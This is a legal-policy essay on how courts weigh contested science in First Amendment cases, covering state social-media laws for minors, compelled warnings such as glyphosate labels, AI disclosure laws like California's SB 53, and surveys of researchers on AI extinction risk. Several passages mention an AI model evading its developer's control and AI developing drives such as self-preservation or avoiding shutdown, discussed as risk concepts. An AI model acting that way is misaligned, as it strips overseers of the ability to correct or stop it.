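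A state law can still receive intermediate scrutiny if it is content-neutral. Florida's 2024 statute, HB 3, bars children under 14 from holding accounts on certain platforms. It covers only platforms that have features such as "like" counts and autoplaying videos, and where at least 10 percent of users under 16 spend an average of two hours a day, according to MediaPost's *Florida Can Enforce Social Media Restrictions*. Unlike Ohio's law, it does not require officials to consider music, celebrities or news.

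A trial judge blocked Florida's HB 3 in June 2025. That November, two of three Eleventh Circuit judges let the state enforce it during the appeal, in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier* (2025). According to the Congressional Research Service, they held that the law was content-neutral, and so subject to intermediate scrutiny, because it defined platforms by "a form of expression, not a subject matter". Writing for the majority, Judge Elizabeth Branch also stressed how little the law restricted, saying it "simply prevents" minors from "creating accounts on platforms that employ addictive features" (quoted by the Florida public radio station WUSF, 2025).

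A different panel of the same court unanimously lifted the trial judge's injunction on October 14, 2026. The panel found the law likely to be constitutional (Perry, *Federal appeals courts backs Florida law restricting social media access for teens*, 2026). Judge Kevin Newsom wrote that the law applied regardless of the ideas on a platform and that "Truth Social is just as likely as Instagram to be affected" (The Straits Times, *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media*, 2026).

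The classification changes what a state has to prove, because a state with a content-neutral law can rely on *Turner* instead of meeting the standard in *Brown*. The advisory, the Facebook study and the surveys probably make Florida's reading of the research reasonable, even though the National Academies read the literature more cautiously. A state with mixed evidence may therefore gain more from rewriting its law's definitions than from commissioning another study.

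However, courts disagree about which definitions are content-neutral. The Congressional Research Service found that a few trial judges had treated laws as content-based merely because they singled out sites for social interaction. One was a Utah law that defined social media much as Florida's does. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held in 2025 that a California law on personalized feeds was neutral, but that law was not limited to social media. Even a neutral law can fail, as Arkansas's did in 2023 when Brooks applied intermediate scrutiny.

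SB 53 assigns its heaviest duties to companies based on their revenue and the computing power they use for training, neither of which depends on the content of their models' output. That should help California argue that its choice of companies is neutral. That argument does not address the separate objection that the law compels speech, and a rule about which answers a model may give would still depend on content.

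### Texas and Georgia: decisions without the science

Texas's HB 18 required platforms to prevent known minors from seeing material that promotes suicide, eating disorders, drug abuse, bullying or sexual exploitation. The trial judge found that this requirement failed strict scrutiny. In July 2026 the Fifth Circuit kept it blocked in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, but declined to consider the constitutional objections. Judge Dana Douglas, writing for the court, held that the requirement conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from being treated as the publishers of what their users post. She admitted that Section 230 might too often work as a "get-out-of-jail free card" for social media companies.

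The court ruled for Texas on other provisions. It held that *Free Speech Coalition* now ruled out the challenge to an age check for sites with large amounts of sexual material. A student group, a teenager, an advertising firm and a man who posts about bipolar disorder had also challenged HB 18 because they feared platforms would respond by removing too much. Douglas held that they lacked standing (the right to sue) to challenge the filtering and advertising rules. Their best evidence was a YouTube executive's statement that the company "may" have to remove all mentions of self-harm for minors, which Douglas said showed little about what YouTube was likely to do.

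People who challenge a law often depend on forecasts too, and courts can be stricter with their forecasts than with a legislature's. In *TikTok*, the possibility that China might demand users' data was enough to support the law. The Texas plaintiffs had to show a substantial risk that a platform would suppress their own speech, because the law regulated the platforms rather than the plaintiffs. Users who sued over limits on an AI model's output would face the same difficulty, but the model's developer would not.

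Judge James Ho partly dissented and would have upheld the Texas law because it "regulates curation, not publication", as quoted by Stempel. NetChoice presented the decision as part of a national trend of courts blocking online censorship. The ruling does add to the number of blocked laws, but it does not support NetChoice's position on the First Amendment or the research, because the court considered neither. Section 230 may also be less useful to AI developers, because a model's output is arguably the developer's own content rather than something a user posted.

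Georgia won on October 15, 2026, the day after the Florida decision, for a different procedural reason. Its law requires platforms to check users' ages and get a parent's consent for accounts held by children under 16. Newsom, again writing for a unanimous panel, relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that anyone challenging a law on its face must address all of its applications, not only the most obvious ones. NetChoice had not supplied a full list of its members that the law covered. It needed to give the court "either hard facts or, at the very least, sufficient briefing", according to extracts published by Reason.

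*Moody* could matter as much as any forecast in a suit against SB 53. A trade group that brought a facial challenge would have to explain how the law applies to each kind of company and document it covers. If the group failed to do so, California could win before the court considered any declarations about catastrophic risk. A company that challenged the law only as applied to itself would avoid this problem, but a victory would protect only that company.

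### Appeals and critics

By August 2026 the Supreme Court had heard two recent challenges to state regulation of online platforms, according to the Congressional Research Service: *Moody*, on content moderation, and *Free Speech Coalition*. Neither concerned minors' access to social media. In August 2025, however, the justices refused to block Mississippi's law on minors' access during an appeal. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the refusal but wrote that enforcing the law would probably violate the First Amendment. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit let Texas enforce a law requiring proof of age to download a phone app and indicated that the state was likely to win its appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas App Store Injunction Remains Blocked, Fifth Circuit Says* (2026).

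So (2026) reported in *Split Cincinnati court rules to reinstate Ohio law on parental consent* that NetChoice indicated after the Ohio ruling that it would appeal. After losing in Florida, NetChoice said it was considering all its options. An appeal in the Virginia case reached the Fourth Circuit in March 2026, so another appeals court may soon have to decide how to treat a law with exemptions for news and sports.

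Supporters of the laws think trial judges have protected companies in ways that harm children. The Ohio Attorney General's *Statement From AG Wilson on Ruling in Social Media Parental-Consent Case* (2026) called the ruling a win for families and the internet "the most dangerous place for our kids". Batchelder's argument about data is a better one for the states. If courts require proof of causation that only the companies' records could supply, and the companies keep those records private, a legislature may never be able to act. If legislatures wait for long-term studies, their laws will also come too late for the children studied, who will have grown up before anyone publishes the results.

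Critics of the appellate decisions reply that the states are restricting speech on evidence that would not justify doing so in any other medium. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, argues in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* that Ohio never demonstrated a compelling interest. Judge Robin Rosenbaum, who dissented from the November 2025 order on Florida's law, wrote that the law "effectively prohibits many minors from speaking at all". An AEI article on that order pointed out that Florida and Mississippi could enforce their laws while the main legal questions were still undecided. A later ruling against the Florida law would come too late for a child who turns 14 during the appeal.

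Clay Calvert was one of the scholars who thought *Brown* asked too much of social science, but in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal* (2026), he called for the Ohio decision to be reversed and described it as an unusual setback for NetChoice. If the Supreme Court takes the case, it will have trouble using it to decide how much proof a state needs, because no scientist testified and only one of the three appeals judges upheld the law on the evidence.

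## Required warnings and disclosures when scientific bodies disagree

The laws in the NetChoice cases mostly controlled who could use a service, while the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require companies to publish information. The closest precedents for the AI laws are therefore cases about warnings and reports that governments require from businesses. Scientific disagreement helps the state under rational basis review, as it helped Tennessee in *Skrmetti*. But in a disclosure case it can prevent the state from relying on the lenient *Zauderer* test, because the required statement may no longer count as "uncontroversial".

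After *Gonzales*, the safest finding for legislators to write into a statute seems to be that researchers are divided about AI catastrophe. But if the same statute requires companies to warn the public about catastrophe, a developer can quote that finding as evidence that the warning is controversial.

### What the Zauderer test requires

Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device. He promised they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. Ohio disciplined him for the omission. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld that part of the discipline, reasoning that a business has only a "minimal" constitutional interest in withholding accurate facts about its services.

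To benefit from this reasoning, a state must first show that its law regulates commercial speech. Commercial speech is mainly advertising, but the Ninth Circuit also includes some reports that companies would never make voluntarily. The court held in *Pharmaceutical Research & Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), a case about an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report to a state agency, that such a report can be commercial speech if it conveys economic information about a product and has no independent expressive meaning. If the required speech is not commercial, the court normally applies strict scrutiny.

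The court then asks whether the information is purely factual and uncontroversial. If so, the disclosure must be reasonably related to a substantial state interest and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. Otherwise, the state must satisfy the stricter *Central Hudson* test.

A statement is factual in this sense if it is literally true and does not mislead. "Uncontroversial" is harder to define. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, including those that opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. The notice was accurate, but in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The justices did not say whether a purely scientific dispute would also rule out *Zauderer*. In a 2024 case on cigarette warnings, the Fifth Circuit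 held that a statement is controversial if its truth is unsettled or if its subject raises a live political dispute. The Ninth Circuit reached a similar position through three cases on health warnings.

### Phones, fried potatoes and weedkiller

In 2015 the city of Berkeley required phone shops to tell customers that carrying a switched-on phone in a pocket might expose them to more radio-frequency radiation than federal guidelines allow. Scientists disagreed about whether phones are dangerous. The Ninth Circuit declined to block the ordinance in *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), because each sentence of the notice was literally true. The notice described the federal guidelines and did not state that phones cause disease. Judge Michelle Friedland, who partly dissented, thought customers would take it to mean that carrying a phone in a pocket is unsafe, which the city had not tried to prove.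 In 2020, after the Federal Communications Commission objected that the notice overstated the danger, a trial judge held that federal law overrode the ordinance.

The other two cases concern Proposition 65, a 1986 California law that requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to a chemical "known to the state" to cause cancer. California must list certain chemicals once the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classifies them as carcinogens. IARC's classification can therefore trigger a warning even if other scientific bodies disagree.

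Acrylamide forms when people fry, roast or bake starchy foods, and it is found in potato chips, toast and coffee. It causes cancer in laboratory animals, and both IARC and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) class it as a probable or likely human carcinogen. But studies of what people eat have mostly found no clear link with cancer. In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Council for Education and Research on Toxics* (2022), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that blocked new lawsuits to enforce California's Proposition 65 warning for acrylamide in food. It found "robust disagreement by reputable scientific sources" about whether acrylamide in food causes cancer in humans. It also thought the word "known" in the warning would mislead shoppers, who could not be expected to know the statute's technical meaning. In 2025 a trial judge permanently barred enforcement of the warning.

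Scientific bodies disagreed about whether glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, causes cancer. IARC classified it as probably carcinogenic in 2015, citing sufficient evidence from animals but only limited evidence from humans. The EPA and regulators in Europe, Canada, Australia and elsewhere concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. They disagreed partly because they were assessing different things. IARC assesses hazard, meaning whether a substance can cause cancer at some level of exposure, while regulators usually assess risk, meaning whether it is likely to do so at the levels people encounter.

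Farming groups and the manufacturer, Monsanto, sued, and a trial judge permanently blocked the warning. During the appeal, California wrote a more careful version, in which it accurately told readers that IARC had classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, that the EPA had found it unlikely to cause cancer, that other authorities agreed with the EPA, and that a person's risk depended on exposure.

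The Ninth Circuit rejected even this version, 2–1, in *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023). Judge Consuelo Callahan wrote that the warning as a whole still conveyed that glyphosate is unsafe, which was at best disputed. *Zauderer* therefore did not apply, and the warning failed the *Central Hudson* test because it did not directly advance the state's interest in health and California could have publicized its opinion itself, for instance on a website. Judge Mary Schroeder dissented and would have sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new wording.

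### When a scientific statement becomes controversial

In these cases, the courts asked whether reputable scientists disputed the particular message that a customer would take from the required words. The number of authorities on each side does not explain the results. IARC was nearly alone on glyphosate, while on acrylamide it had the EPA's support for the general classification, yet both warnings failed. Disagreement about the wider subject was not enough to defeat a warning either, since Berkeley won even though the dangers of phone radiation were in dispute. Its notice survived because two of the three judges read it as a description of federal guidelines. If they had read it as Friedland did, it would probably have failed too.

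This rule protects companies from having to endorse one side of an unresolved question about their own products. Its main weakness is that a company can help create the disagreement. In 2025 a journal retracted a widely cited review from 2000 that had found glyphosate safe, partly over concern that Monsanto employees had helped write it without credit. Courts can also give an agency's conclusion more weight than its reasoning deserves. In 2022 a different Ninth Circuit panel had ruled that substantial evidence did not support the EPA's finding on glyphosate. The EPA stood by its science, and the majority in *Wheat Growers* still counted the agency's view as part of the disagreement.

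A law requiring developers to label chatbots with a warning that AI may cause a catastrophe would almost certainly fail under these cases. Attributing the warning to particular researchers and adding that others disagree would not change this, because California tried both with glyphosate and still lost. A state defending the law could argue that regulators have not examined frontier models and declared them safe, whereas they did declare glyphosate safe. That is a real difference, but the acrylamide warning failed without any such declaration about food. The distinction between hazard and risk would also be a problem. A test may show that a model can give useful advice on handling a pathogen, which is closer to a finding of hazard, but customers would probably read a label about it as a statement of how likely a disaster is.

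A notice modeled on Berkeley's would have a better chance. If a government set a threshold on a published test, it could require a developer to state that its model had exceeded the threshold. Researchers could disagree about whether the threshold mattered and still agree that the statement was true.

### Warning labels on websites

Several states want websites to carry mental health warnings, but courts have so far been unreceptive. The Texas law challenged in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* originally required pornographic sites to warn that pornography is potentially addictive and harms brain development. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit blocked those warnings because their claims were too contentious to be upheld under *Zauderer*. The Supreme Court's later decision concerned only the law's age-verification requirement.

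Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required social media companies to show minors information about how social media affects their health once they had used it for an hour in a day, or if they used it late at night. NetChoice sued, and a federal judge blocked the law in November 2025, before it took effect. Minnesota's 2025 law, which requires a warning label for adults as well as children, has also been challenged.

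California's version, AB 56, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Platforms must tell young users each day that the Surgeon General has warned of significant mental health harms associated with social media and that social media "has not been proven safe" for them. After three hours of use, the warning must stay on the screen for at least 30 seconds. NetChoice challenged the law in October 2026, claiming that California was using concern about mental health as a back door to restricting speech (Bilyk, 2026, *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*). It also argues that the state may not force services to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government (Law360, *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*).

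AB 56 is cautiously worded. The Surgeon General and the National Academies, whose 2023 reports seemed to conflict, could both accept that nobody has proved social media safe. But the glyphosate warning was cautious too, and the judge in the California case has to follow *Wheat Growers*. A teenager who sees a warning for 30 seconds will probably conclude that social media is harmful, which researchers dispute.

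### xAI v. Bonta

The first AI company to bring one of these challenges was Elon Musk's xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, and the law it challenged involves no forecast. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, including where it came from, roughly how much there is, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect, arguing that the law compelled speech, destroyed the value of the company's trade secrets and was too vague.

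On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that he started with strict scrutiny, as Ninth Circuit precedent required, but found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models. xAI had argued, citing a legislative analysis, that the real purpose was to root out certain kinds of bias. Bernal replied that this language came from a supporter's testimony and that the statute does not require disclosures about bias.

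Bernal was inclined to think the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he did not apply *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has rarely used it outside misleading advertising. He applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test and concluded that it was too early to tell whether California had required more disclosure than necessary. He also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later. xAI can fairly object that the state bears the burden of proof under *Central Hudson* and, under *O Centro*, bears the same burden at the preliminary stage. A judge who could not yet tell whether the law was too broad should therefore arguably have ruled against California.

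On appeal, xAI argues that commercial speech is only speech that proposes a transaction, and that the company has no economic motive to publish the summaries. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief for California with 28 scholars and groups, answers that a food company has no motive to mention saturated fat either. The nonprofit also notes that xAI compared training data to ingredients when arguing that the data was a trade secret, but now resists the comparison with ingredient labels. California argues that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, as quoted in Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

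The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision ten days later (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The decision may not address scientific disagreement much because, according to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, xAI has dropped its argument that the summaries are controversial. The case could still change the law for other disclosures. If the court confines *Zauderer* to misleading advertising, a state will lose the lenient test even for undisputed facts.

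A broad ruling could also endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A spokesperson for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that the suit was like an existential risk, because xAI would probably lose but a win would have enormous consequences.

### Emissions data and climate forecasts

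Nine days before that argument, the Ninth Circuit decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, which more closely resembles a challenge to SB 53. The case concerns two California climate laws. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) described the decision as a partial victory for the business groups that sued.

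The Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the majority treated these figures as commercial speech because they are factual, concern the company's own operations and matter to investors. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether *Zauderer* was available, and it credited studies in which similar reporting reduced emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. It held that emissions from suppliers and customers were too remote from a company's operations for reports on them to count as commercial speech, and that the requirement to report them probably failed strict scrutiny.

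SB 261 probably failed strict scrutiny too. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court objected that companies would have to predict uncertain events, such as new legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and judge how climate change should affect their strategy. It regarded these as value-laden opinions on a politically contested subject, which companies had to give within a framework the state prescribed. It took this view even though companies could write the reports in their own words.

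Lawyers cannot be confident which standard a court will choose in such cases. The trial judge applied rational basis review to SB 253 and intermediate scrutiny to SB 261, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chamber of Commerce v. California Air Resources Board*. The appeals court applied a stricter standard to each law. Its ruling is preliminary, and WilmerHale expected one side to seek further review.

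### What the cases mean for SB 53

SB 53 does not require developers to say that AI is dangerous. The duties it does impose resemble different precedents, and some look much more likely than others to survive a legal challenge.

| Required speech | Closest precedent | California's position |
|---|---|---|
| A label saying that AI may cause catastrophe (not in SB 53) | Glyphosate warning | Very weak |
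| The developer's safety framework | Existing content policies, discussed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* | Fairly strong |
| A summary of the developer's assessment of catastrophic risk | Climate risk reports | Uncertain |
| Reports of safety incidents to a state office | Drug company reports in *Stolfi* | Strong, if the reports stay factual |

A developer would rely on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) to challenge the risk assessment. California had required large social media companies to report whether and how they moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The state argued that the law only required transparency, since companies could adopt any policy they liked. The Ninth Circuit held that the requirement was probably unconstitutional. It reasoned that a company's existing terms of service and policies might be commercial speech, but its opinions about those policies were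 "different in character and kind". To comply, a company would have to describe its practices in the state's categories and so reveal its views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". California settled the case in 2025 and agreed not to enforce those provisions.

A developer could argue that "catastrophic risk" works the same way. The legislature defined the term to include a model's evasion of its developer's control, which some researchers consider a fantasy. A company that shares their opinion must still assess the possibility and publish a summary. Even if it dismisses the danger, it takes a position in a public debate it might prefer to avoid. A related 2024 decision, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, strengthens the argument. The Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement that online businesses assess the risk of exposing children to harmful content, because the businesses would have had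 to give opinions on what is harmful. Those assessments went to the state on request and were not public, so sending SB 53's summaries only to officials might not solve the problem.

California's best answer is that an SB 53 assessment concerns the developer's own product. Whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen is a technical question, and the results matter to businesses deciding whether to use the model. A developer that reports them is not giving an opinion about other people's speech, as in *X Corp.*, or about future legislation and corporate strategy, as in the climate case.

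That answer is convincing for test results and for a list of the safeguards a developer has installed. It is weaker for a conclusion about how likely a model is to escape control, which is a prediction on a disputed subject. California could reduce the danger by interpreting the law to require developers to disclose test methods and results, while letting each developer decide whether to estimate a probability. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly advise legislators not to make companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. But officials and the public would lose some of the judgment they most want, since the developer's staff know the model best.

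If a court did apply strict scrutiny, California would also have to explain why it chose disclosure. Morrison Foerster reports that the court in the climate case suggested the state could have regulated emissions directly instead of making companies discuss them. The equivalent for AI would be mandatory security measures or limits on dangerous models. Such rules would burden speech less but cost developers far more than publishing a summary, and the California legislature chose disclosure partly to avoid imposing them.

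## Surveys of AI researchers on extinction risk

Several of the disclosure cases depended on whether reputable scientists disagreed, and both sides of a lawsuit could find a survey of AI researchers to cite. In the largest survey to ask for a probability of extinction, at least half of the researchers put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, or permanently disempower it, at 5 percent or more. In another large survey, about 3 percent named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, as their greatest worry about AI. The same people could truthfully have given both sets of answers, because one question was about how likely the outcome is and the other was about what worried them most. A judge who saw only the figures might think that one survey must be wrong.

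### How the 2023 survey worked

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes the survey it ran in October 2023. The group tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. It found email addresses for 20,066 people, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people responded, or 15 percent of those with working addresses. It offered $50 for taking part and sent at least four reminders. The invitation gave the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about risk would not be especially likely to respond.

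Every participant had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist one day, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". On that assumption, they estimated how good or bad it would be for humanity in the long run by dividing 100 percent among five outcomes. Each also received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

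| What participants estimated | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Chance of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Chance of the same outcome from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 51% |
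| Chance that AI advances cause the same outcome "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

A median of 5 percent means that half the participants gave 5 percent or more and half gave 5 percent or less, not that researchers agreed on 5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a mean of 16.2 percent on the question with 1,321 answers. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. A lawyer could accurately quote either number, so a judge should ask for both.

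The median of 10 percent for loss of control may be a result of rounding rather than a sign of special alarm, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5 and 10. If 47 percent of them give at least 10 percent, the median is likely to be 5, and if 51 percent do, it is 10. A difference of four percentage points between groups of this size could well be chance. Extinction through loss of control also cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction.

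Advocates often cite the share of researchers who put the risk at 10 percent or more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites this share, 38 percent, soon after claiming a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI could be catastrophic. The figure is accurate, and the proposal includes the condition that AI must first outperform humans at every task. But 62 percent of the participants put the risk below 10 percent, so the figure is poor evidence of a consensus. A legislature that copied the claim into a statute would be making a false finding of consensus, like the one in *Gonzales*.

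### An old result

The survey took place less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, and by December 2026 it was more than three years old. Researchers' opinions about the speed of AI progress were already changing quickly. In 2022 they collectively expected a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060, and a year later they had moved that date to 2047.

Their opinions about danger changed less. The median probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent between 2022 and 2023. This stability suggests that the 2023 result still roughly reflects researchers' views, but only a new survey could confirm it. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and said the results were coming soon, but it does not seem to have published them.

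Other researchers still use the 2023 figures for comparison. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), published in November, asked 241 AI models the survey's question. It cautions that the models' answers probably reflect their training data, including published polls of experts. A lawyer who offered such answers as new evidence might therefore be repeating the 2023 survey's results.

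A state that relies on the survey should expect a developer to quote Justice O'Connor's warning in *Turner* about outdated information on fast-changing technology. The state could reply that the survey was fairly recent when California passed SB 53 in 2025, but that reply will get weaker with each later law.

### Who answered and who did not

A low response rate distorts a survey only if the people who didn't respond would have answered differently. Without any assumption about them, the 2023 survey shows only that about 1,560 of the 18,459 researchers with working addresses, or 8.5 percent, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. The same calculation would discredit almost any survey, so 8.5 percent is not the best estimate, but any higher estimate depends heavily on the checks for bias.

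Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. Industry researchers were 61 percent as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66 percent as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average. Most of these differences had little effect on the answers about extinction. The median answer was 5 percent among both university and industry researchers. Among participants with at least 1,000 citations, 59 percent gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5 percent or more, compared with 58 percent of all participants. The share was somewhat lower, at 48 percent, among people with more than 20 years in their field.

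Critics also suspect a bias towards people who fear AI, who may have been more willing to take part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, concedes that this is probably true of researchers who work on existential risk. She argues that they are too few to matter, because only about 10 percent of participants said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Few people can have quit because they objected to the questions, since 95 percent of those who answered any of them reached the end.

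About 15 percent of those who opened the survey closed it without answering a question. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he read the questions and declined to take part because many were written from the perspective of people who expect doom. If many skeptics did the same, the published figures are too high. This bias is probably limited, because people who had not answered anything could see only the first three pages, and extinction came up only on the third.

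Grace's best evidence comes from participants who said they had given the subject little or no thought. Hardly any of them can have joined out of fear of extinction, and their median was also 5 percent, which largely rebuts the objection that worried volunteers produced the result. But it also makes the answers harder to describe as expert opinion, because the participants least likely to be suspected of bias had, at most, discussed the subject a few times.

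### Objections to the questions

Dietterich also objected that participants had to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, which some researchers doubt. This is a fair criticism of the long-run question, but the three questions about extinction contained no such assumption and drew answers at least as high.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part. He told Scientific American that the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most researchers consider the risk a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask. Her reply justifies asking the question, but van Erven's complaint still limits how a court can use the answers. A judge cannot tell whether a participant who wrote 5 percent was thinking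 of an engineered virus, a war or a machine takeover, and so cannot tell whether a particular law would reduce that risk.

Grace also acknowledges that the extinction questions cover permanent and severe disempowerment, and that participants may have had that in mind more than literal extinction. A brief that cites the survey for a 5 percent risk of extinction is therefore inaccurate, because it leaves out disempowerment.

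Critics have also pointed out that AI Impacts has received funding from organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace answers that funding for this work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please donors, and that much of the money went to participants to reduce bias. She addresses the donors' influence, but a research group's own interests can also affect which questions it asks. AI Impacts has published its questions and anonymized data, so a skeptical expert witness could check its work.

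### Building AI and predicting it

Grace and colleagues write that their participants are experts in AI research but not in forecasting, and that nobody should treat their predictions as a reliable guide to the truth. Their results are good evidence for this. Participants collectively gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better than people by 2047, but they gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second milestone should take 69 years longer.

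Small changes in wording can have even larger effects on estimates of rare disasters. In a separate study, college graduates gave estimates of AI extinction risk nearly a million times lower when they were shown examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that this explains her results, arguing that a researcher who believed the risk was one in a million would have typed 0 or 1, not 5. Her argument is persuasive for people who already had a tiny number in mind, but many participants may not have had any number in mind until she asked for one.

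The average of many rough guesses can be accurate if the errors cancel out, but they will not cancel if researchers have read the same articles and make the same mistakes. Superforecasters, who have a measured record of accuracy on short-run questions, gave a median of 0.38 percent for extinction from AI by 2100, far below the researchers' figures.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) uses a survey of 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning to look for the causes of disagreement. Their opinions fell into two clusters. Some saw future AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that people can always turn it off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Others saw it as an agent that might develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

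Participants in the first cluster also knew less about AI safety research. Overall, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown. Field suggests that some skepticism about AI risk comes more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it.

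If skeptics doubt the risk because they know less about AI safety, a state's lawyer could ask a court to discount their views. The evidence for that explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. Worry may also lead people to read about safety, rather than the reverse. Field recruited most of his safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship he took part in, and including them would strengthen the correlation whatever its cause. He also had participants read short passages, mostly about the dangers of AI, and their opinions barely changed.

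Field's results show that people can be skeptical about extinction and still support precautions. Of his participants, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, and they could testify for either side in a debate over legislation.

### The survey in which 3 percent named existential risk

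In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) criticize the 2023 survey for treating researchers as if their expertise let them see the future. They think asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers, and they analyzed 4,260 responses. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

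The researchers then sorted 3,718 answers into categories, giving each answer up to three. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse at 9.9 percent and misinformation at 8.8 percent. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent. That figure depends partly on how they drew the categories, because they counted "alignment and control" (4.0 percent), "advanced AI" (2.0 percent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent) separately. Together with existential risk, these make up at most 12 percent of answers. That total is still small, but it would be the largest category.

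Karanam, a member of the survey team, summarized the result in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". She qualifies this later in the article, writing that the 3 percent figure does not tell the full story. Her headline answer does not follow from the survey question, because respondents could name only one worry and may have had several others.

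### How both results can be true

Among 100 researchers whose answers matched the 2023 survey, 42 would put the chance of extremely bad long-run outcomes from high-level machine intelligence below 5 percent, 20 would put it at 5 percent or more but below 10 percent, and 38 would put it at 10 percent or more. The median estimate would be 5 percent. If asked for their greatest worry, three of those 38 would name extinction, and the other 97 researchers would name something else.

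One of the 97 might think that AI has a 5 percent chance of ending human civilization some day and a 50 percent chance of causing mass unemployment within 20 years, and that it is already filling the internet with falsehoods. She might then name misinformation because it is happening now. Her two answers are consistent because one is about how likely a disaster is and the other is about which problem is foremost in her mind.

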